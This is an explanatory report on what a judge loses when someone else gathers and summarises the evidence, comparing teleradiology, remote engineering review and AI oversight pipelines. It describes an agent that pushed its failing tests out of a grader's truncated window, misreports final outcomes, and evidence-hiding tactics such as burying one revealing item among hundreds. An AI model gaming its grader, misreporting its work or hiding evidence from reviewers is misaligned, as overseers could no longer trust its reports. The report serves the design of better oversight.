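# Information lost when one party gathers evidence and another judges it: teleradiology, remote engineering review and AI oversight

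## How evidence gathering and judgment come to be separated

In many kinds of expert review, one party examines a case and another decides it. A technician in a small hospital runs the CT scanner at night, and a radiologist in another town reads the images. An inspector photographs a cracked beam, and an engineer in an office decides whether the bridge stays open. AI developers and public testing bodies now divide the review of AI systems similarly. One model condenses the record of what an AI system did, and another model or a person gives the verdict. In this report, the gatherer is the party that examines the case directly and decides what to record or send, and the judge is the party that gives the verdict. Splitting the work allows reviews that would otherwise be impractical, but it also creates new points at which a problem can be missed.

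In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe one AI review of this kind, which used software they built at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the company Meridian Labs. An AI agent (a language model that can run programs and use other tools) was given a research question in machine learning and had to produce a finished paper. It started 79 sub-agents, and the whole run came to about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or very roughly ten million words. A model then labelled each of the coordinating agent's 580 outputs by activity, such as debugging or writing up, and the software placed the labels on a timeline with links back to the transcript. A human reviewer can start from the timeline and open the transcript where something looks odd. Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising", and the reviewer has to find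 out whether the agent had few ideas or the labelling model missed them.

The labelling model in that review was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that had done the work. Developers also use weaker models to summarise the evidence. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model), Anthropic describes a review of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. The older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 summarised the episodes, and staff read the summaries along with underlying transcripts. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, roughly one in 3,750, and a person checked their noteworthy claims. In the review of Opus 4.8, described in its May 2026 system card, the summarising model also rated every summary for how surprising or concerning the behaviour looked, so the quality of the summaries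 limited the quality of the ratings.

### Why reviewers divide the work

In AI oversight, the most obvious reason for separating evidence gathering from judgment is the length of the transcripts. A single run can fill hundreds or thousands of pages. Pilditch and colleagues point out that few people can read such transcripts well, because a reviewer needs to know the subject and connect events that are far apart in the text. Reviewers also don't get more time when a new model is released.

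The evidence is also scattered across messages, tool results and half-finished files. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that replaces exact match, a strict rule for scoring answers, with a looser test of similar meaning. The program still runs and passes its existing tests, but its scores now measure something different. An agent that drops incomplete records from a data set changes the population that the analysis describes. Either choice may be reasonable, but the user would want to know about it, and the evidence of it may be only a few lines long.

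Privacy is also a factor when a developer monitors its own users. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic cites privacy and scale as obstacles to having people read traffic that no automatic filter has flagged. Its monitoring system summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. This also helps reveal abuse that only shows up across many interactions, such as click farms, which fake online engagement in bulk.

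Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and says there is no documented case of a leading lab using the field's protocols in production. One such protocol is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the judge assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task, so debate also separates the judge from the case. Summarising pipelines like Anthropic's are simpler than debate and already in use.

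Factored cognition is the idea that people or models can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small questions, giving each to someone who sees only part of the whole, and combining the answers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, which break a hard evaluation into simpler ones that humans can supervise. A factored oversight pipeline applies this pattern to AI review, with different models or people retrieving, summarising and judging the evidence. The pattern works only if splitting the problem preserves the information that matters to the whole question, which is far from guaranteed. For example, a reviewer who reads only one file may think a changed scoring rule is harmless, when someone who knows what the scores are for would see that it matters a great deal.

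### The same division in hospitals and engineering

Hospitals separated evidence gathering from judgment largely because they were short of staff. In *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) studied a German network in which eight smaller hospitals sent their night and weekend CT scans to the university hospital in Greifswald. The technician who ran the scanner and the physician who wrote the request gathered the evidence, and the on-call radiologist in Greifswald judged it. The radiologist could speak to both of them but not to the patient, and could not open the patient's earlier scans because the hospitals shared no image archive. When the same radiologists read scans of Greifswald's own patients, they had the earlier scans and medical files and could talk to the patient.

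In remote engineering review, an inspector, contractor or drone operator at the structure takes photographs, measures cracks and movement, and writes a report. An engineer elsewhere uses this material to judge whether the structure is fit for use. The engineer can ask for another photograph but cannot tap the concrete or look behind a panel that nobody opened.

An AI agent under review writes much of the record itself, so it is often the first to gather evidence in its own case. This complication does not arise in teleradiology, where patients do not take their own scans.

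### Where a problem can get lost

A *collection error* occurs when evidence that matters never enters the record or nobody retrieves it. In the research-paper run, Pilditch and colleagues' software traced which sub-agents had read files written by others. It did not parse some of the shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or the direct messages, so its tables omitted exchanges made through them.

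In a *handover error*, the gatherer has the evidence, but the judge receives it blurred or misstated, or never receives it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 system card describes a case involving a grading model that decided whether an agent could stop working. The grader received only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. The agent concluded that the grader was wrong about some failing tests. It then set out to avoid the word "failed" and to produce so much clean output that the earlier failures would drop out of the grader's window, though they would remain in the full transcript. The missing scans in the German network were also handover errors, at least where the sending hospital had them on file.

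A *judgment error* occurs when the judge had the evidence needed and still decided wrongly. In Greifswald, an attending radiologist reread the night's scans during the next regular day shift, using the same images as the on-call reader. Some corrections added a fracture that the on-call reader had missed.

A wrong verdict can come from an error in gathering evidence or in judging it, and it can be hard to tell which from the verdict alone. *OmniStepBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI judges may infer success from plausible output without checking the evidence of what the agent actually ran. If the judge had that evidence, this is a judgment error and a better judge might fix it, but a better judge would have no more evidence to check if nobody kept an audit log.

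### The detection chain

For a review to catch a real problem through the evidence, each step has to go right:

P(detected) = P(collected) × P(passed on, given collected) × P(judged rightly, given passed on)

In the case of the agent that changed the scoring rule, suppose for illustration that the gatherer picks out the changed code with probability 0.9, the summary mentions it clearly with probability 0.9, and the judge then recognises it as a problem with probability 0.8. The problem comes to light with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. Of 1,000 such problems, 100 would never enter the evidence, 90 would be lost in the summary, the judge would miss 162, and the judge would catch the other 648. The review would miss more than a third of the problems, even though no step looks bad on its own.

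A flawless judge would raise the total only to 0.81, because 190 of the 1,000 problems never reach the judge. Whether to spend money on the judge or on the earlier steps therefore depends on where problems are lost, which cannot be determined by testing the judge alone.

Multiplying figures from separate tests is risky because the probabilities are conditional. A judge who catches 80% of problems in clear, complete files may catch fewer when each problem is described only in one vague sentence of a summary. The formula also assumes a single pass, so it leaves out the second chance a judge has to catch a problem after noticing a gap and asking for the missing file.

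### Counting misses and false alarms

The chain covers only cases in which a problem exists. False alarms come from cases with no problem and arise in other ways, so they need a separate count. For example, a summariser may write that an agent deleted a test when the agent only moved it, and the judge, reading the summary correctly, then condemns good work.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that a review flags, 0.648 in the example. *Specificity* is the share of sound cases that it clears. If 100 out of 10,000 agent runs contain a problem and the specificity is 0.95, the review flags about 65 of the bad runs and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Somebody has to go through all of these roughly 560 flags, and only about one in nine marks a real problem.

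Developers can make a classifier raise fewer false alarms by letting it miss more real cases. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a classifier for episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. Anthropic deliberately made it flag only clear-cut cases, and it flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes in the training environments that the card uses to compare models. The true rate is probably higher because the classifier is so strict, but nobody can work out how much higher without knowing what share of real cases it catches.

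To calculate sensitivity and specificity, auditors must count errors against an answer they treat as correct, called the *reference standard*. It can come from surgery or a laboratory result, but often it is just a second reading. Storjohann and colleagues used the attending radiologist's corrected report. A *discrepancy* is a difference between a first report and a later one, and it is major if it could change treatment. Two senior radiologists in the study graded each discrepancy by its consequences. Adding a harmless sinus finding to a report about a suspected stroke ranked low, and changing the estimated age of a stroke ranked high. Of 7,209 reports, 433 (6%) had clinically important changes.

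That 6% measures how often the two readers disagreed, not how often reports were wrong. The second reader may be wrong, and if both readers miss the same thing, no discrepancy is counted. Storjohann and colleagues could not check the final reports against what happened to the patients, because data protection rules required them to delete the identifying data.

### Why a second checker can share the first one's gaps

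If a file looks exactly the same whether or not the problem exists, any checker, however skilled, will flag bad cases and sound ones equally often. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI monitors read agent transcripts that contained nothing to distinguish the two. Their average accuracy stayed at chance, between 49.6% and 50.3%, as the transcripts grew from 2 turns to 64. In another condition the monitors averaged 86.3% on 16-turn transcripts, so they were capable of much better.

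An audit that rereads the same file can hide such gaps entirely. In the earlier example, 810 of the 1,000 problems reached the judge's file, and the judge caught 648. A second checker who reads that file without error finds all 810, so the audit puts the judge's sensitivity at 80%. It counts the other 190 problems as sound cases on which both readers agree, and so does not show that the review's true sensitivity is 64.8%.

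Proofreading of the teleradiology cases in Greifswald took place at the receiving hospital, which had no access to the senders' earlier scans. Both readers would therefore probably have missed any finding that only an earlier scan could reveal.

Repeated AI judgments have the same problem. Pilditch and colleagues had Opus 4.7 label every output five times, and the five labels for research activity matched on 474 of the 580 outputs. Each pass read the same output with up to three neighbours on either side. Pilditch and colleagues treat the agreement as a measure of repeatability and say that validity would need an outside comparison, such as independent human labels. Human labellers using the same transcript could correct the model's misreadings, but they could not supply events missing from it.

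*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on any AI judge that works from a fixed packet of material. The packet may hold the agent's whole trajectory (its messages, reasoning and tool calls), and that trajectory may look complete. The environment state, which is the files, settings and data as the agent left them, can still contradict it. A checker has to open the files or run the program again to find out.

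## What theory says a judge loses by seeing only a report

A better judge could catch some of the problems that a review misses, but not all. To find out which, mathematicians and economists study an ideal judge. This judge knows how often each kind of evidence turns up in sound and in faulty cases, updates on it by the rules of probability, and picks the verdict with the lowest expected loss. If this judge still does worse with a report than with the evidence behind it, the difference is due to the report rather than the judge's reasoning.

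### The data-processing inequality

Write θ for the true state of the case (say, fault or no fault), E for the evidence the gatherer collected and R for the report. If the gatherer knows the case only through E, the three form a chain, θ → E → R. For any such chain, the *data-processing inequality* holds:

I(θ; R) ≤ I(θ; E)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit of information. The inequality means that a report contains no more information about the case than the evidence behind it. Xie writes in *Lecture 4* of a Duke University course on information theory, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

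The proof is short. Take the information that E and R jointly give about θ, and split it up in both possible orders:

I(θ; E, R) = I(θ; E) + I(θ; R | E) = I(θ; R) + I(θ; E | R)

The term I(θ; R | E) is zero because someone who already has the evidence learns nothing more about the case from the report. So the loss is exactly I(θ; E | R), how much more a reader of the report would learn about the case by seeing the evidence.

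The result applies however careful the gatherer is and however long the report, and it applies again at every later step. In a system that summarises summaries, like Anthropic's usage monitoring, a detail omitted from the first summary cannot be recovered in the second unless the system returns to the original interactions.

E has to include everything the gatherer observed, which can be more than the file contains. If a CT technician writes in a note that a patient winces when lying on one side, the note contains information that the images don't. A judge who asks for the raw images instead of the note could therefore lose information.

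### Blackwell's theorem

The inequality measures information in bits, but a judge cares about the harm from wrong verdicts. The statistician David Blackwell dealt with that harm directly when he compared "experiments", meaning any sources of evidence whose outcomes have known probabilities in each state of the case.

A report is a *garbling* of the evidence if the gatherer produces it by a rule, possibly a random one, that depends only on the evidence:

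P(r | θ) = Σₑ K(r | e) P(e | θ)

K(r | e) is the probability of sending report r after seeing evidence e. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the theorem as three equivalent conditions:

- The report is a garbling of the evidence.
- Every decision strategy open to a judge with the report is also open to a judge with the evidence.
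- Every ideal judge, whatever their prior beliefs and costs, does at least as well with the evidence as with the report.

An ideal judge can't do worse with the full evidence than with a report that is a garbling of it. The judge could always apply the gatherer's rule to the evidence, write the same report, and decide from that alone.

The converse also holds, though it is harder to prove. If every judge does at least as well with one source as with another, the second source must be equivalent to a garbling of the first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for two possible states and left the general question open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with extending the result to experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

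By the converse, if neither of two report formats is a garbling of the other, each is better for some judge. A review team choosing between them therefore can't tell which is more informative without knowing what the judge needs the report for.

### Sufficient reports

A report loses nothing if it is *sufficient*, meaning that the judge would arrive at the same probabilities from the report as from the evidence, P(θ | R) = P(θ | E). *Sufficient Statistics* traces the idea to R. A. Fisher in the 1920s and Jerzy Neyman in the 1930s. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) explains that, in Blackwell's terms, sufficiency concerns garblings that involve no randomness, such as a total or an average calculated from the data.

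Xie's example is a bent coin that lands heads with unknown probability. After 1,000 independent tosses, the number of heads is a sufficient report on that probability. Given that number, every order of heads and tails is equally likely no matter how bent the coin is, so the report can leave out the order.

But the report is sufficient only for that question. If the judge later wonders whether someone made up the data, a strict alternation of heads and tails would be a strong sign of faking, but the judge couldn't see that pattern from the total of 500 heads. Reviewers use the term *incidental finding* for a problem outside the question that the case was sent to answer. A report can contain everything needed to answer its own question and still omit every incidental finding.

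Whether a report is sufficient also depends on what other evidence the judge has. Blackwell showed that a better source stays better when the judge adds further evidence, as long as that evidence is independent of the source once the true state is fixed. Without independence, a gatherer can leave out something that looks useless but that the judge could have used. Xie gives the example of two fair coins tossed separately. Seeing the second coin doesn't help you guess the first, but if you also know the total number of heads, you can work out exactly how the first one fell. Similarly, the width of a crack today may mean little to the inspector who measures it, but an engineer who has last year's width can use it to see whether the crack is growing.

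### A test with three readings

Suppose that 20% of structures have a fault, and that a test gives one of three readings. With a fault, it reads clear, ambiguous or alarming with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Without one, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Out of 1,000 structures, the results would be:

| Reading | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | 560 | 6.7% |
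| Ambiguous | 60 | 200 | 23.1% |
| Alarming | 100 | 40 | 71.4% |

If missing a fault counts as a loss of 5 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, a judge should flag any structure whose chance of a fault is above one in six. A judge who sees the full reading therefore flags the ambiguous and alarming cases. This judge misses 40 faults, for a loss of 200, and raises 240 false alarms, for a loss of 240. The expected loss is 0.44 per structure, and 20% of faults are missed.

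Now suppose the gatherer must report either "problem" or "no problem". A lenient gatherer reports an ambiguous reading as "no problem". The judge then receives "no problem" reports for 860 structures, of which 100 (11.6%) are faulty, and passes them all. The loss rises to 0.54, and 50% of faults get through. A cautious gatherer reports an ambiguous reading as "problem". The judge would have flagged those cases anyway, so the loss stays at 0.44.

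If a miss and a false alarm both cost 1, the judge should flag only structures that are more likely faulty than sound, and the comparison reverses:

| What the judge receives | Loss if a miss costs 5 | Loss if both errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Lenient report | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Cautious report | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If missing a fault is as bad as rejecting a sound structure, the judge would pass ambiguous cases, so the lenient report loses nothing. The cautious report marks both ambiguous and alarming cases "problem". Only 40% of the structures marked this way are faulty, so the ideal judge passes them too and misses every fault. The cautious report is therefore worthless, although its rule looks safer.

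The full reading gives 0.186 bits of information about the fault, the lenient report 0.155 and the cautious report 0.122. When missing a fault does serious harm, the judge is better off with the cautious report than the lenient one, even though it contains less information, because what it leaves out doesn't affect the verdict.

A gatherer therefore can't tell what is safe to leave out without knowing the judge's question and how bad each kind of error would be. In this example, the right way to report an ambiguous reading changes when a miss becomes about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Few requests for a scan or an inspection state such a ratio, and the judge may never have worked it out.

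The gatherer can give the judge everything needed without knowing the costs. Blackwell proved in 1951 that a judge loses nothing if the gatherer replaces the raw data with the probability of each state, calculated as if all states had been equally likely at the start. In the example, the gatherer need only report how many times as likely the reading is with a fault as without one: 0.29 for clear, 1.2 for ambiguous and 10 for alarming. The judge can then apply any prior and any costs. But the gatherer must get these figures right and know which states the judge wants to tell apart.

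### Uncertainty absorption

In practice, gatherers usually send conclusions. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. The recipient can then do little to check the inferences and has to trust the sender. March and Simon also saw this as a source of power, since whoever absorbs the uncertainty influences decisions that formally belong to somebody else.

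The ideal judge in Blackwell's theorem is partly protected by knowing the gatherer's rule. When a lenient gatherer reports "no problem", this judge knows that the reading may have been ambiguous and puts the chance of a fault at 11.6%. A real judge may assume that the reading was clear and put the chance at 6.7%.

The mistake can make a report worse than no report. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1, so flagging a case is worthwhile when the probability of a problem is above 9.1%. With the full reading, the expected loss is 0.64. A judge who knows the rule is lenient flags everything and has an expected loss of 0.80, the same as with no report. A judge who misunderstands the rule passes all the "no problem" cases, and the expected loss rises to 1.04. Most of the increase over the full reading comes from the misunderstanding (0.24), and the rest comes from the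 missing detail (0.16).

AI agents that pass results to one another can absorb uncertainty in much the same way. One agent may report that a fix "probably works on the cases tried", and the next may record that it works. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) says early research suggests that the way agents relay and combine uncertainty signals can amplify, weaken or distort the signals' value as evidence. The paper also leaves open whether stating the uncertainty fixes the problem, since people may become overconfident in the stated figure.

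In 1982, *Organizational Information Systems* distinguished summarising, which aims to shorten a message while keeping its meaning, from modification, which changes the meaning. Modification can be an honest mistake caused by the limits of the people involved, or it can come from their motives.

### When the gatherer can withhold evidence but not fake it

Many parties that gather evidence have a stake in the verdict. A contractor wants its work approved, and a licensed plant operator may supply much of the evidence its regulator relies on. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory on such cases into two branches, by whether the informed party can lie.

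In the branch that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, the evidence is verifiable, so the gatherer can hide it but not fake it. Suppose each contractor runs the three-reading test and wants the judge to think a fault is as unlikely as possible. If all contractors kept quiet, the judge would put the chance of a fault at the base rate of 20% in every case. A contractor with a clear reading shows it, because that lowers the estimate to 6.7%. Silence now implies an ambiguous or alarming reading, so the judge's estimate for silent cases rises to 40%. Contractors with ambiguous readings then show them too, because that lowers the estimate to 23%. Only contractors with alarming readings still keep quiet, so the judge treats silence as an alarming reading.

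Economists call this process unravelling. It gives the judge all the information without a rule forcing disclosure, but it depends on several assumptions that often fail in oversight.

To infer from silence that a result was bad, the judge has to know that the gatherer has the evidence. Suppose 10% of tests give no reading for innocent reasons, and the judge can't tell which. Contractors with alarming readings can then stay silent and look the same as those with no reading. The judge's estimate of the probability of a defect in a silent case falls from 71% to 49%, and if half of all tests give no reading, it falls to 26%. If wrongly passing a case is as bad as wrongly failing one, the judge passes every silent case at either rate, because both estimates are below 50%. A reliable log of which tests produced a reading would restore the inference, even without the results. An AI agent that runs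 a test and deletes the output benefits from the same uncertainty if nobody logs its commands.

Disclosure also has to take little effort or money. A gatherer whose evidence is only slightly better than what the judge would assume from silence won't spend much of either to show it.

The judge also has to know what the gatherer wants. A contractor who hopes to sell repairs would hide readings that show no fault, so that contractor's silence would be a good sign. Forcing gatherers to declare their interests can lead them to disclose less. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller whose profit on each item is unknown to the buyer. The seller discloses information about value to steer buyers towards more profitable items. If the seller has to reveal the profit, steering stops working, and the seller may stop disclosing.

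Finally, the judge has to notice what the report leaves out. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model is cheaper over its lifetime. A sceptical buyer would ask about the comparisons that aren't on the chart, but first has to think of them.

### When the gatherer can say anything

The other branch covers *cheap talk*, which is communication that takes no effort or expense to send and that the judge can't verify. If the gatherer only wants the most favourable verdict, cheap talk is useless. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm asks job applicants how good they are, and they all say they are good. When the two sides' interests overlap, the judge can believe some of what the gatherer says.

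Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a receiver can learn from the report of a sender who knows a number exactly, such as the severity of a defect. The receiver chooses a response based on the report. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the number falls in. If both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better as their interests become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct proof.

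A standard version of the model shows why the ranges appear. Suppose severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The engineer wants to respond to the true figure, but the inspector wants a response 10 points higher. If the engineer believed exact figures, an inspector who found 40 would report 50. The engineer would learn to subtract 10, the inspector would add more, and exact figures would lose their meaning.

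Two broad messages can survive: "below 30" and "above 30". The engineer responds to them with 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An inspector who finds exactly 30 would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, and so has no reason to prefer one message. Anyone with a lower finding prefers the lower message, and anyone with a higher finding prefers the higher one. As the gap in interests grows, fewer messages survive:

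| Inspector's bias, in points | Most messages possible | Engineer's typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 |
| 25 | 1 | 28.9 |

A bias of one point leads to a typical (root mean square) error of nearly six points, because the inspector can't make small differences believable. With a bias of 25 points, the engineer learns nothing. The ranges are also widest at the top of the scale, so the engineer learns least about the most severe defects, which are the ones this inspector has an interest in exaggerating.

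These figures depend on a single exchange about a single number, with a bias that both sides know. If the judge can spot-check reports and punish false ones, lying risks a penalty and the exchange is no longer cheap talk. A second inspector with a different bias may also help. The model also assumes that the sender already has the information, but a real inspector has to work to get it and may not bother. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) extends the model to an expert who must make this effort to learn anything before giving advice.

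The record of an AI agent's work usually contains both kinds of evidence. The agent's statement that all tests passed is cheap talk if nobody checks it, but a testing program's log that the agent can't edit is verifiable. It isn't clear how well these models describe AI agents, which may not have stable interests or reason strategically about the judge. But Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 describes an agent that tried to push its failed tests out of its grader's view. That agent behaved much like the contractor with an alarming reading.

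### Judges with limited attention

The data-processing inequality and Blackwell's theorem assume a judge who can use all the evidence, which is their biggest limitation as guides to practice. Blackwell's argument relies on the judge being able to ignore any extra evidence, but a real judge has to spend time reading the evidence to know what to ignore.

Suppose that one document out of 100 reveals a fault and that the judge has time to read 20. If the judge picks the 20 at random, the chance of reading that document is 20%. If a gatherer picks them and includes that document 70% of the time, the chance rises to 70%. The gatherer's selection helps whenever it includes the document more often than a random selection would.

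A judge with time to read 80 documents would find the fault 80% of the time without help, so cutting the file down to the gatherer's 20 would make the judge less likely to find it. Reading the gatherer's 20 first and then 60 of the others would raise the chance to 92.5%. A selection therefore works best as a guide to the full file, provided the judge goes on to open that file.

Daft and Lengel (1986) argued that a major problem for managers is a lack of clarity rather than a lack of data. This fits findings that some AI judges do better when someone has organised the evidence. Neither contradicts Blackwell, because a clearer file lets the judge use more of the information in the raw file but adds none.

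Limited attention also weakens the protection that disclosure offers. A gatherer who wants to hide one revealing document in a set of 100 can add 900 irrelevant ones and hand over everything. A judge who reads 20 of the 1,000 at random then has a 2% chance of finding it, even though the gatherer has withheld nothing.

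## Experiments that withhold or change what radiologists are told

Radiologists rarely meet the patients whose scans they read. Most of what they know about a patient comes from the request, a short form on which the referring doctor should describe the symptoms and history and state the question the scan needs to answer. Radiologists call this clinical information, or the history. They might overlook it, rely on it too heavily or believe it when it is wrong, whereas an ideal judge could only gain from having it. Since the 1960s, researchers have run experiments to find out how clinical information affects radiologists' accuracy.

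### Reading the same images twice

In the usual experiment, radiologists read a set of images with little or no information about the patients. Weeks or months later, when they have probably forgotten the images, they read the same set again with more information. Researchers then compare both sets of answers with a reference standard. Because the images and readers are the same, a difference in accuracy probably comes from the information.

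Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reviewed 20 studies, 16 of which measured accuracy. Most found that clinical information helped, and two found no change in accuracy. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reached a similar conclusion from 16 earlier articles, none of which found that the information made readers significantly less accurate. But the benefit was smaller when readers got real histories than when researchers made up plausible ones, perhaps because real requests often lack detail or contain errors.

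A later review by Kehn Yapp and colleagues covered 22 studies, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* Readers did better with the clinical history in 15 studies, about the same in six and worse in one. The three reviews cover many of the same decades of research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

The studies vary in quality, and Castillo and colleagues gave them a median score of 4 out of 9. More than half used X-rays, some from as long ago as 1963, and one had only seven cases.

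### Knowing where to look

Some of the clearest gains come from telling the person reading an X-ray where the patient is hurt. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992), in *The importance of clinical details when reporting accident and emergency radiographs*, showed five radiologists and two emergency doctors 50 sets of X-rays, 30 with a subtle fracture and 20 controls. The readers got the history and the exact site of the injury for half of the sets, and only a rough description, such as "injured hand", for the rest. Six months later they read all the sets again with the two halves swapped, so that any benefit from practice or memory would be spread evenly between the two conditions.

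Knowing the site raised the readers' accuracy from 72.3% to 80.3%. That is 28 more correct diagnoses out of 350, all of them in fracture cases. On the controls, the readers were right 110 times out of 140 either way, so the extra detail reduced misses without adding false alarms.

Sarwar, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Graphic representation of clinical symptoms*, tested a smaller addition, a drawing with the site of the pain marked on it. Seven radiologists read X-rays from 226 foot examinations, always with a written history. They also got the drawing for about half of the examinations, and six months later they repeated the readings with the halves swapped. With the drawing, they found 73% of the fractures instead of 67%, and specificity hardly changed (94% against 93%). They also took three seconds less per case.

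Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, had three radiologists look for tumours in CT scans of 84 cancer patients, 20 of whom had no active cancer. At least three months later, the radiologists read the scans again with the information from the original requests, except for any suspected diagnosis. They found 83% of the primary tumours the second time, up from 73%.

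These three experiments give a rough idea of how many misses are due to the handover and how many to the judge:

| What the readers looked for | Missed with less information | Missed with more information | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle fractures, with the site of injury added | 32% | 19% | 42% |
| Subtle foot fractures, with a pain drawing added | 33% | 27% | 18% |
| Primary tumours, with the request added | 27% | 17% | 38% |

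Between about a fifth and two fifths of the misses disappeared when the readers got a few more words or a mark on a drawing. In a hospital, those misses would count as handover errors if the referring doctor knew these details and left them out. The misses that remained were judgment errors or cases in which the image barely showed the problem.

The split would probably differ in everyday work. More than half of the cases in both fracture experiments had a fracture, and the researchers had chosen subtle fractures. In the cancer experiment, the information always came with the second reading, so practice may account for some of the gain.

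Inexperienced readers may gain the most. In Schön and colleagues' experiment, a trainee with one year of experience went from 70% to 86% accuracy on primary tumours, while a radiologist with 15 years went from 85% to 92%. Only the trainee's improvement was statistically significant. For cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, the trainee went from finding 8 of 19 cases to 14, while the most experienced reader found 5 both times. The benefit also varied by type of cancer, with detection rising from 63% to 89% for lung tumours but not improving for liver tumours. With only three readers, it is hard to separate the effect of experience from other differences between them.

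### Seeing more or guessing better

A reader who calls more images abnormal will catch more problems but also raise more false alarms, so a rise in sensitivity alone doesn't show that the reader has become better at telling abnormal images from normal ones. *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 1992) used a measure that accounts for both detections and false alarms. Six trainees and two qualified radiologists read X-rays from 109 patients, about half of them normal, and rated their confidence on a six-point scale.

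Researchers can turn such ratings into a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They first count only the most suspicious rating as "abnormal", then the top two ratings, and so on, each time plotting sensitivity against the share of normal cases called abnormal. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a reader only becomes more willing to call cases abnormal, they move along the same curve and the area doesn't change.

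The average area in Song and colleagues' experiment rose from 0.75 without the history to 0.84 with it. The reading without the history always came first, so practice may again explain part of the rise.

Even a larger area under the curve doesn't prove that the readers saw more in the images. A reader who knows that a patient has been coughing up blood could rate the X-ray as more suspicious without looking at it, and would be right more often than by guessing. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) describes a study in which women with breast symptoms had a mammogram and then an ultrasound scan, and readers judged the ultrasound with or without the mammogram in view. On a simple comparison, having the mammogram in view increased the area under the curve by 4.6%. When the researchers added the mammogram result to the ultrasound reading in both conditions,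 so that the final verdicts drew on the same evidence, the differences became much smaller. Most of the apparent gain had come from what the mammogram itself showed rather than from a better reading of the ultrasound.

The source of the gain matters unless the radiologist's report alone settles the diagnosis. The referring doctor often combines the report with a history that the doctor already knows, and may then count the history twice. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, that the history triples the odds, and that the scan on its own quadruples them. The correct probability is then 57%. If the radiologist's conclusion already takes the history into account and the doctor triples the odds again, the doctor will arrive at 80%.

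### When more information makes little difference

In one of the larger experiments that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) gave five readers 247 chest X-rays with and without a history. The history made no significant difference to how well they detected any of the abnormalities tested, including nodules and collapsed lungs. Reading with the history took 6.5 seconds longer on average. The histories followed general rules that could apply to any examination. Castillo and colleagues contrast them with requests written for one particular type of scan, which did improve reports.

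Extra information may also make little difference because readers already know what matters most. Von Kummer and colleagues (1996) told six readers which side of the body was weak in 45 stroke patients, and this made no significant difference to how they read the brain scans. The readers knew from the start that all the scans came from stroke patients. They also read each scan twice only 30 minutes apart, so many of them may have remembered their first answers.

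A history may also add little when the image already shows the answer clearly. Mullins and colleagues (2002) looked at reports on patients with suspected early strokes. Radiologists detected 52% of strokes on CT when the request mentioned stroke and 38% when it didn't. On MRI, which shows early strokes much more clearly, they detected about 95% either way. The study didn't compare readings of the same scans with and without the history, and doctors may have mentioned stroke more often when the signs were obvious, so the CT difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The MRI result is easier to trust, since a history can't add much when readers already find nearly every stroke.

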